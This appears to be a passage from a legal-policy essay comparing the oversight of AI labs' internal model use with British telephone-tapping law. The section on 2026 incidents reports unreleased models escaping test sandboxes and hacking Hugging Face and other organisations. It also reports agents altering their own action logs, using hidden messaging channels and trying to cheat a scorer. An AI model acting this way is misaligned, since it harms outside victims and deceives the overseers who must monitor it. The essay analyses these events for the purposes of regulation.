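Kwon and Casper emphasise that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, which they treat as the threshold that triggers the duties. The texts of the laws suggest a smaller problem, because "extensively" appears only in the requirement to describe how a company reviews its assessments before wider use. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualification, so a developer could not avoid them by claiming that only a few researchers used a model. The 10^26 threshold seems a more serious gap in the American laws. Kwon and Casper's criticism is stronger for the EU, where it is unclear whether the main duties apply at all.

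The second gap is that neither state requires a new assessment after a model has changed by a particular amount. A company might assess a model in January, then in February train it further on the company's code, give it new tools and connect it to other agents. Each change could seem minor even if together they made the model much more capable. The quarterly summary eventually gives the regulator another chance to notice, but it may describe a model that has changed again since the company tested it.

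The EU's Code deals with this better by requiring signatories to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. But the company decides whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". A telephone warrant was easier to review because the line it named stayed the same from month to month.

The information gap is the most serious of the three. California and New York receive summaries, not the test data behind them, and neither Act provides for routine inspections to check that the summaries are accurate. A company that lied could face a penalty, but officials would first need a reason to suspect it. Kwon and Casper also criticise California for not requiring developers to register. This is probably a minor weakness, since companies with more than $500 million in revenue are fairly easy to find. It is harder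 to find out which models they use internally and what those models can do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins from the premise that outsiders cannot see what happens inside those labs. The company has published figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents, and it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Outsiders could learn more from this than from the quarterly summaries, but no statute requires it.

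### Six months inside a Californian company

Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model in California using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its staff use the model to write code and run experiments from January through June 2027. The company then retires the model without releasing it.

California does not require the company to tell anyone before staff start using the model. The company must already have published a framework, and it must follow its own procedure for reviewing the risks of extensive internal use. If it assesses the catastrophic risk in January, a summary should reach the Office of Emergency Services by about the end of March, and a second might arrive in June. If the company had instead chosen a reasonable six-month schedule, the office might receive its first summary just as the model was being retired.

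In April, an engineer finds that the model, during ordinary work rather than a test, switched off a monitoring tool to finish a task and then concealed this. The company must decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did, the company has 15 days to report it. If managers decide in good faith that it did not, they do not have to send an incident report, but an employee who reasonably believed that the danger was serious could report it to the Attorney General.

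The other laws depend largely on where people use the model:

| Law | If staff use it only in California | If staff in New York and Paris also use it | What an official would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework, summaries and reports of critical incidents | The same | The company's general approach, its summaries and any incident it reported |
| New York's RAISE Act | No duties for this model | Probably registration, summaries on an agreed schedule and 72-hour incident reports | In the second case, the company's identity and much the same information as California |
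| EU AI Act | Probably none, if nobody uses its output in the Union | Arguably the full duties for a model with systemic risk | Potentially a great deal if the company accepts that the Act applies, otherwise perhaps only its framework |
| US federal law | No specific duty to report internal use | The same | Whatever the company volunteers or another investigation reveals |
| UK law | None | None specific to frontier AI | Whatever the company volunteers |

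Even in California, an official might not know the model's name, how many people used it, what systems it could change or how it had performed in each test, because the Act does not require a summary to include this information. The public would see only the framework and, later, an anonymised account of any critical incident.

If the company instead used 9 × 10^25 operations to train the model, California would require no summaries or incident reports for it, however capable it was. The possible EU duties would remain, because the model would still be above the EU threshold of 10^25.

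### Is there now a statutory code?

Some statute law applies to internal deployment. A statutory code would go further and settle who may use an unreleased model, when, how and under whose review, but SB 53 leaves nearly all of this to the developer. Any employee may use the model for any lawful purpose once the company allows it, and the Attorney General's main task is to check whether the company followed its own document. "No overall statutory code" is therefore still a fair description of California law, and it fits federal and British law even better.

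The closest British parallel to SB 53 is section 80 of the Post Office Act 1969. The government argued at Strasbourg that this section had turned administrative practice into law, so ministers would have needed a new Act to change the practice. SB 53 does something similar with a company's framework, but the company can rewrite the framework itself and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

SB 53 at least makes clear where the discretion lies. The EU AI Act could come nearer to a code, because it combines duties to control risk with a public authority that can investigate. But whether it covers a model used only by its developer's staff is still open to differing interpretations, as the meaning of section 80 was in 1984.

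## What happened when unreleased models broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations, also during tests. Neither company had intended the break-ins. The incidents were the first serious test of the laws on frontier AI, and officials had trouble finding a duty that clearly applied.

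### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of that environment, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

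An OpenAI research model did most of the work, with a smaller part done by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same scale that OpenAI also offers to customers. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model, for internal research, and the company never intended to release it.

Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
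| Late May | Agents in training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff shut the service down and fixed some flaws, and tests resumed on 7 July |
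| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another internal alert led to an investigation | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and connected the two events |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | |

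Poor communication was therefore part of the problem. The staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the channel or its significance. OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how serious this failure was. In the technical report, OpenAI says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that they should have.

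METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate study the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In the first public account, in July, OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored, so that they could cheat.

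The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The warnings in May and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the study's scope. The study is good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about why staff let the tests continue, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for that.

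### The Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, the earliest from April. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the tests.

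Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

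Only the last of these models was purely internal. It may have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after a longer investigation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. While collecting records for METR, Anthropic staff also found a fourth incident, from January, which the company's first search had missed. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

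Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute is a government body, so giving the tests to a public body would not, by itself, prevent this kind of harm.

### Were these tests internal deployment?

The tests probably do not count as internal deployment under Kwon and Casper's definition, because staff were studying the models rather than using them for other work. OpenAI's research model is a borderline case because a few employees also used it for research, but the break-in did not come from that use.

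The tests were also unlike ordinary office work. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and let the models reason for much longer than its products allow. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

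OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in the hacking tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

For these reasons, the incidents are weak evidence of how often an internal model doing routine work would attack an outsider, but much better evidence for METR's 2025 argument that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They also suggest that a law limited to internal deployment would apply too late, because the damage occurred during testing and the first warnings came during training.

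### Did California's law require a report?

KQED concluded in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported any. KQED also said that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

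The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and only to tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained successful alterations, all small. California could argue that this was deception and that the exclusion does not cover it.

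It would then have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statements might help, because the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said models could now cause loss-of-control incidents. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not its staff. The research model would also have to exceed the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, and OpenAI has described the model's size only by comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

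Anthropic probably had even less to report under this definition, because it found no sign that its models had tried to hide evidence or evade oversight.

If OpenAI had to report, the 15 days would have run from about 20 July to 4 August. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED does not say whether these included California's Office of Emergency Services. Because SB 53 requires a report only to the state, outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the Act, told KQED that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished.

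### Fifteen attorneys general and one subpoena

Other states turned to older laws. In a letter dated 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running this type of test until it could show that it could do so safely. None of the fifteen came from California, New York or Illinois, the states that have passed laws on frontier AI. The officials based their letter on "public reporting", so they may have known little about the incident beyond what the press had reported.

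On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further, issuing a subpoena as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wanted details of every employee involved in training the model and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand. OpenAI had until 14 September to respond. It said it would give its technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

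Consumer law fits these facts badly because it mainly protects customers from unfair or misleading treatment, and no customer had bought the research model. Malone had a similar difficulty in 1979, when no statute dealt directly with his complaint. But Alabama, unlike Malone, can use a subpoena to demand information before anyone has decided whether OpenAI broke the law. The answers could show who knew about the early warnings, which METR was not asked to investigate.

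Criminal law was no easier to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion intentionally, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this intrusion.

### Europe's first test of the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model.

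OpenAI changed its description of that model during the first week. Its announcement on 21 July called the model a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggested that customers would eventually get it. On 28 July the company added that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters because the Act would eventually have applied to a model on its way to European customers.

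The Commission could counter that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the incident, and that one of its agents copied private data into a public dataset. Article 55 could cover Sol's part if OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market by then. The same reasoning might apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic has offered to customers. For the research model, the Commission would need something like Pistillo's argument that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. But a temporary test environment is a poor example of such a system, and the Act separately excludes some research and testing.

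In October the AI Office sent both companies information requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first enforcement test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all.

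The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. That argument looks more promising against OpenAI than a complaint about late reporting, since the company announced the incident the day after it made the connection. It would also bring the Commission closer to the main problem, that the tests continued after the June alert.

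### How each practice came to light

Malone learned of his tap by luck, through a police officer's notebook, whereas Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it and announced it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

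OpenAI might have discovered what had happened without Hugging Face's help, since its own alert on 19 July led it to the stolen credentials. But Hugging Face confirmed the connection, and after its public announcement OpenAI could not easily have kept the incident secret.

When Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations affected by the Anthropic incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. It has since notified all the affected parties. Anthropic started looking only because of OpenAI's announcement, which followed Hugging Face's. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the incidents at Anthropic might have stayed unknown for much longer.

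The Home Secretary had approved the tap on Malone's telephone, but nobody at OpenAI approved an attack on Hugging Face. A closer British equivalent would be a tap without a warrant, which Lord Diplock could not have found by checking a sample of warrants. A review of OpenAI's formal approvals would probably have missed the break-in too. Someone had to examine what the models were doing to find it.

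Once the facts were public, OpenAI was far more open than the British government, which never said how much it had intercepted. OpenAI published a long technical report that included the ignored warnings and the embarrassing finding that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It had less reason for secrecy, since disclosing a failed test does not ruin a continuing investigation. Still, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

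OpenAI's disclosure is limited evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because its victim had already gone public. Anthropic's is stronger evidence, because the company told organisations about intrusions they had not noticed. We can infer little about other developers from either case. KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of this kind, and that no law in force required public disclosure. The other developers may have had no incidents, or they may have missed them, as Anthropic missed one of its own even when it was looking.

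## Does the comparison hold when the developer oversees itself?

In 1980 a telephone tap involved four separate parties. The police asked for it, the Home Secretary approved it, the Post Office carried it out, and Lord Diplock reviewed the system afterwards. When an AI company uses its own unreleased model, that company fills most or all of these roles.

| Role | Telephone tapping in 1980 | Internal use of an unreleased model |
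|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The police | The company's research and product teams |
| Who approves? | The Home Secretary | The company's senior executives |
| Who carries it out? | The Post Office | The company's engineers, on computers it owns or rents |
| Who reviews? | Lord Diplock | The company's board and safety staff, and sometimes outsiders it has chosen |

### How separate were the British bodies?

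The British roles were less separate than they appear in the table. All four parties were public bodies or officials, and Judge Pettiti objected at Strasbourg to how much the minister controlled. The Home Secretary was also the police authority for London, so he was responsible for the force that submitted police applications to him.

But the arrangement did make it hard for the police to act alone. As Hansard records, Merlyn Rees told the Commons in 1979 that only the Post Office had the technical means to tap a line. A detective who wanted an unauthorised tap therefore had to persuade someone in another organisation to place it, and that person risked prosecution.

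Post Office staff could also speak for themselves through their union. The Post Office Engineering Union asked to submit comments in Malone's case because of its "specific occupational interest", according to the European Court of Human Rights. Pettiti noted that the union had referred to proposals for magistrates to issue the warrants. Engineers at an AI company can object too, but they would be objecting to the employer that wants the work done and has approved it.

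The closest equivalent to the Post Office may be a cloud provider, because developers rent much of their computing power. A cloud provider could in principle refuse to run a model that lacked proper approval. But providers have no general duty to ask what a customer's model is doing, and some have invested in their customers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic.

Diplock's role would be the easiest for a company to copy. The legal scholar Scott places him at the forefront of a practice in which senior judges audit the use of secret powers without deciding particular disputes. A developer could appoint a retired judge to do the same. But Diplock already had a secure post on the country's highest court, while a reviewer paid by a company may hope to be hired again.

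In a case about ministers' warrants against an opposition newspaper, the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield argued for separating these roles. The London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* quotes his view that the officer carrying out a search should not be left to assess the information behind it: "The magistrate ought to judge." The Home Secretary was not a magistrate, but he was separate from the detectives. At an AI company, the executives who approve a model's use are also responsible for the research it will speed up, so on this point the company's safeguards are weaker than those that failed at Strasbourg.

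### Boards, evaluators, lawsuits and reputation

A company faces other pressures that might make up for this. Its board can dismiss the chief executive, for instance, while Diplock could only report to the Prime Minister. Gomez and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice also asks companies to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for obtaining evidence that their risk controls work. But they cite a warning that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-led companies.

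OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. The dispute showed that a board can have the legal power to overrule an executive but be unable to make the decision last, although it was not about one model.

Directors also have duties to the company, which may conflict with the interests of outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its stated public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue the directors for failing to do so.

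Besides their two internal oversight bodies, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers give relevant government agencies information about an internal model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. This would probably make oversight more independent than another internal committee would, because somebody outside the company could question the company's conclusions. They addressed these proposals to companies, but added that they were not judging where it would be best to intervene.

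Outside evaluators can examine a model directly, whereas Diplock relied mainly on documents and on what departments told him. Gomez and colleagues mention METR's tests for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research's work on deception and Irregular's tests of hacking skills. But the developer usually decides whether to commission this work. Diplock likewise depended on the government for access, but his access was continuous.

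Legal liability is a stronger check in one respect, because a company cannot withdraw it. If an unreleased model damages another business's computers, that business may be able to sue for negligence without a special statute on AI. Malone was in a weaker position, because he could not persuade Megarry that tapping under a warrant was a legal wrong. The British government pointed to remedies for taps without a warrant, including injunctions and private prosecutions, but these were of little use to people who never learned that their phones had been tapped.

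Liability has a similar weakness in the AI case, because a victim has to discover the damage and trace it to a model. It also applies only after harm occurs, so a company pays nothing for a reckless decision that happens to hurt nobody. A catastrophe, meanwhile, could cost far more than the company could ever pay. Lawsuits are therefore the weakest deterrent when there is a small chance of very large harm, which is the kind of risk that worries people most about frontier models.

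A company's reputation suffers only if people find out what it has done. Stix and colleagues also expect the developer furthest ahead in automating AI research to be able to increase its lead. If they are right, a company might accept some risk of embarrassment to move faster. Its reputation among its own employees could matter more, because they know more than the public and are expensive to replace.

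These pressures can all make a company more careful. But they don't normally let an outsider stop a model's internal use before it starts, whereas the Home Secretary could stop a phone tap by refusing a warrant.

### A minister and a chief executive

Before 1985, Home Secretaries defended the tapping system largely by asking for trust. Rees told the Commons that successive Parliaments had been willing to trust successive Home Secretaries, and that this was "its own safeguard". In 1980 his successor, Whitelaw, said tapping was acceptable in a democracy only if ministers controlled it and the public trusted them to do so responsibly.

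Voters could at least withdraw that trust. Labour lost a general election a month after Rees spoke, and he left office, although tapping was not the reason. But elections are a weak safeguard, because voters judge a whole government at once and seldom know anything about its secret decisions.

The public cannot vote out a chief executive. The company's owners may be able to, but they share the profits from a risky decision while much of the possible damage falls on other people. A minister is also supposed to act in the public interest and has to defend himself before political opponents, whereas an executive's main duties are to the company. An executive may still be more careful than a minister, and some AI executives have warned about the risks for years.

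In one respect, a company is easier to control than a government. Whitelaw could use the government's majority in the Commons to defeat the 1981 attempt to regulate phone tapping by statute. An AI company can lobby against a bill but normally cannot vote it down. A parliament can also regulate a developer without restricting the powers of its own ministers.

### Does *Malone* apply only to the state?

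A critic of the comparison can object that *Malone* was about the limits of state power. Article 8 restricts interference "by a public authority". Officials need legal authority to intrude on private life because the government can arrest, tax and imprison people, and they cannot take their business elsewhere.

A private company normally starts from the opposite position and may do whatever the law does not forbid. This freedom is valuable because a company that needed legal authority for each new use of its own software would have to ask permission for much harmless work. On this view, comparing OpenAI with the Home Office is wrong in principle, however poor OpenAI's internal checks may be.

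People who want a strict rule for the state often cite *Entick v Carrington*, the 1765 case about the search of John Entick's house. The constitutional lawyer Adam Tomkins, whom Endicott quotes, reads it as establishing that the government may do nothing without clear legal permission, while individuals may do anything the law does not expressly forbid. A famous sentence from the judgment, about where to look for the law, seems to support him: "If it is not to be found there, it is not law". However, Lincoln's Inn, a society of English barristers, has questioned whether the judge, Lord Camden, ever said it.

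Endicott argues that Tomkins reads too much into the case. Camden treated the minister like any private person who sent people to break into a house and take papers. The following year Camden advised the government that it could ban wheat exports by proclamation, without an Act of Parliament, so he can hardly have believed that ministers needed express permission for everything.

Endicott seems right about what the court decided. On his reading, the case applies to companies as well as ministers, because neither can excuse a legal wrong by saying someone senior approved it. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the break-in, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed its own safety framework. But under the case, OpenAI would not need legal authority to use a model in ways that wronged nobody.

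### Was Megarry wrong to give the state a citizen's freedom?

Megarry described England as "a country where everything is permitted except what is expressly forbidden", and he allowed the state to benefit from that freedom. Green credits Malone's case with helping to end the state's freedom to interfere with people's lives without a legal basis. That is a fair account of secret surveillance, but English judges kept Megarry's principle in some other areas.

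The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013) examines the later history of advice that Sir Granville Ram, a senior government lawyer, gave in 1945. Ram advised that to learn the limits of a department's powers "one must look at the statutes to see what it may not do". The Treasury later took this to mean that ministers could do anything a natural person could, unless legislation prevented them.

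The Constitution Committee called this "Ram doctrine" inaccurate. Unlike a private person, a minister spends public money and has to act rationally and respect human rights. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, told the committee that the doctrine was a fabrication and that Ram had never said what officials attributed to him.

The courts have been less clear. In 2000 the Court of Appeal let the Health Secretary keep a list of people considered unsuitable to work with children, although no statute expressly authorised it, reasoning that a private person could have kept such a list. In 2008 Lord Justice Carnwath doubted this reasoning and thought the government could use such powers only for public purposes, but another judge in the same case distanced himself from these remarks.

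Judges in New Zealand have also disagreed. *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* (Mortimer, 2012) contrasts *Malone* with a 2011 case about police video surveillance. Chief Justice Elias considered the filming unlawful because no law authorised it. She wrote that public officials, unlike citizens, were not free to do whatever the law did not prohibit.

Mortimer prefers Megarry's approach, partly because government could not work effectively if it needed specific authority for everything it did. He would let public bodies act without such authority as long as they broke no law and infringed nobody's legal rights. This is sensible for buying furniture or keeping records, but it would not have helped Malone, because Megarry found that the tap infringed none of Malone's legal rights.

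This approach is also difficult to apply to the Post Office. Mortimer accepts that a body created by statute has only the powers its statute gives it, and the Post Office had been a statutory corporation since 1969. On his view, it should have needed a legal power to tap telephones. Section 80 of the 1969 Act may have provided one for taps under a warrant, but Megarry held that no authorisation was needed.

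Megarry's critics are persuasive about secret surveillance by the state, but their argument makes the comparison with AI harder to defend. They object that he let the government tap phones because there was "nothing to make it unlawful", when only private persons should have the freedom to do whatever the law does not forbid. A private company normally has that freedom, so their objection does not apply to an AI developer.

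A much more powerful company might raise some of the same concerns as a state. Stix and colleagues warn that one developer's automated research could give it enough undetected power to disrupt democratic institutions. But this is a prediction, and courts do not treat companies as public authorities because of what they might become.

### Private calls and shared risks

Tapping also harms people differently from most of the dangers of internal AI use. When the police listened to Malone, they intruded on an identified person's private conversation. A developer that runs a dangerous model may expose millions of people to a small additional risk, and most or all of them may never be harmed.

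The Strasbourg court narrowed this difference by letting Malone complain about the whole system without proving that the police had listened to his other calls. But he belonged to a fairly small group, people suspected of receiving stolen goods. If everyone in the world could complain about a risk that an AI company might be creating, the courts would in effect be deciding general policy.

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in a climate case against Switzerland in 2024. It refused to hear the individual applicants because climate change had not affected them severely enough to make them victims in the legal sense. But it heard an association of older women, and found that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by failing to put adequate climate rules in place. The Court can therefore sometimes protect people from a widely shared danger. However, it relied heavily on climate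 science and international agreements, and stressed that climate change was a special case. The evidence on catastrophic risk from AI is much less settled than the evidence on climate change.

Some harms from internal models would be closer to the one Malone suffered. If a model broke into a company and copied private messages, it would affect the correspondence of particular people, who might be able to prove it. For them, the main difference from tapping would be that the developer had not intended it.

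### Must a state regulate dangerous private activities?

European human rights law partly answers the objection about private companies. A state can breach the Convention by failing to protect people from others, as well as by harming them itself. Lawyers call this duty to protect people a positive obligation.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The explosion killed 39 people who lived in a slum built without permission, according to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. About two years earlier, an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. The Court held that Turkey had violated Article 2, which protects the right to life.

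The Court said that the duty to protect life covers any activity, "whether public or not", that could put lives at risk. The duty applies especially to inherently dangerous industrial activities, according to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. States must set up laws and administrative arrangements that deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the Court expected these to cover licensing, operation and supervision. This comes close to requiring a statutory code, whether the operator is a ministry or a company.

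However, the tip was under the authorities' control, so the Court did not need to decide what Turkey would have owed the victims of a purely private operator. The authorities also knew of a specific danger to the people living next to it. A government may not know that an unreleased model exists, and experts disagree about how likely such a model is to kill anybody.

In a passage reproduced in the case summary *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, the Court added that public authorities are often the only bodies that know enough to explain accidents of this type. With frontier AI, the developer has most of that knowledge, and a government could hardly protect the public without first requiring the developer to share it.

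The Court came closer to the AI problem in *Vilnes v Norway* (2013), a case about divers who had worked for private companies in the North Sea. The companies used different decompression tables, which showed how quickly divers could safely return to the surface, and treated them as business secrets. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because Norway had not ensured that the divers received essential information about the risks. This supports requiring private companies to disclose information even when the dangerous practice is something they compete on. But the divers were an identifiable group facing serious physical danger at work, whereas the people at risk from an internal model may have no connection with the company.

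### Monitoring by a private employer

*Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017) applied a positive obligation to private communications. Bogdan Bărbulescu worked in sales for a private company, which banned personal use of its equipment. In 2007 the company recorded several days of his messages on an internet account, including some to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

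The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 8 by eleven votes to six. The employer was not a public authority, so the breach was the Romanian courts' failure to protect the employee. They had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, whether it had good reasons to read the messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

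This shows that a *Malone*-like concern with secret monitoring can extend to private companies. But the Court left states considerable freedom to decide whether they needed a specific law on monitoring at work, and it required above all a proper check for abuse. General employment law and careful judges might therefore be enough.

For AI developers, *Malone* applies most directly to monitoring done for safety, such as Anthropic's planned searches of its development logs, which would cover staff as well as models. In Europe, *Bărbulescu* would be relevant to how the company treated the staff. *Malone* has much less to do with the danger that a model poses to people outside the company.

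### How far do these duties reach?

Positive obligations bind states, so nobody can bring a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in Strasbourg. A person could bring one against the United Kingdom, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the argument is not entirely theoretical. The British government would probably reply that it already has laws on health and safety, computer misuse and data protection. The Court usually allows governments a wide choice of methods, so it might accept this unless the government had ignored a serious and specific danger.

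The United States is not a party to the European Convention, and its Constitution generally restricts only government. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had received repeated reports that a man was abusing his young son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy, causing permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state had no general duty under the Constitution to protect people from private violence.

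If an American court would not find such a duty there, it is very unlikely to find a constitutional duty to regulate unreleased AI models. The general rule has exceptions. The ban on slavery applies to private persons, and other constitutional limits can apply when a company acts on the government's behalf, but ordinary commercial research would not normally fall under these exceptions. Congress and the states may still pass laws on internal deployment, as California has done.

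The argument from positive obligations therefore supports part of the comparison. It shows that, at least in Europe, a government can be at fault for leaving a dangerous private activity to the people who profit from it, but it does not show that a developer needs legal authority before it uses its own model. Someone bringing a case like Malone's today would have to complain about the government's failure to regulate the company rather than the company's lack of a warrant.

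### The years before 1937

The contrast between a minister and a company matters less for two other parts of the British story. One is the Post Office's theory before 1937 that any operator of a telephone service could tap calls. This theory did not depend on the operator being a public body, and it resembles a developer's claim that it may use whatever it has built.

Even then the roles were more separate than they are at a developer. The police wanted the information and the Post Office had the equipment, so the police had to ask the Post Office. An AI company both has the model and wants the work done. But the Post Office was a government department whose minister could be questioned in Parliament.

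In the 1979 debate recorded in Hansard, Alexander Lyon said that under the 1937 change, the Home Secretary's warrant was simply a way to restrain the Post Office, which could otherwise tap any line it liked. He complained that MPs still did not know what was happening inside the Post Office.

This history suggests two separate steps. In 1937 ministers gave the decision to someone outside the organisation that ran the equipment, and in 1985 Parliament put the rules into law. AI developers have mostly not taken the first step, since their executives still approve their own companies' work. A company could take it voluntarily by giving an outside body the power to refuse permission. That would be an improvement, but the company could take the power back, just as ministers could have abandoned the 1937 policy.

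### Metering

Metering looks like an even better match in legal form, because the Post Office gave its records to the police voluntarily, under conditions that no law imposed. The Strasbourg judgment compares the Post Office to a bank, which also holds records the police may want. A company that runs an unreleased model for its own business also acts voluntarily, under few legal rules.

But the details of the metering ruling help the developers. The Court objected to the Post Office giving the records to the police, not to its using them for its own purposes. By the same reasoning, a developer that uses a model only for its own research is like the Post Office checking a bill, and the ruling gives no reason to stop it.

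The ruling would become much more relevant if the company used the model to help the state watch people. Suppose a developer in Europe ran an unreleased model over its customers' private conversations and voluntarily gave the police a list of suspicious users. The developer might say that it had only helped, and the police might say that they had compelled nobody. But in 1984 the Court found that metering violated Article 8 even though the Post Office had given its records to the police voluntarily.

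Metering is therefore a close parallel for one possible use of internal models, but a poor one for AI research, the use that causes most concern. The years before 1937 are more instructive for AI research because the main problem was also that the organisation with the equipment could decide alone what to do with it.

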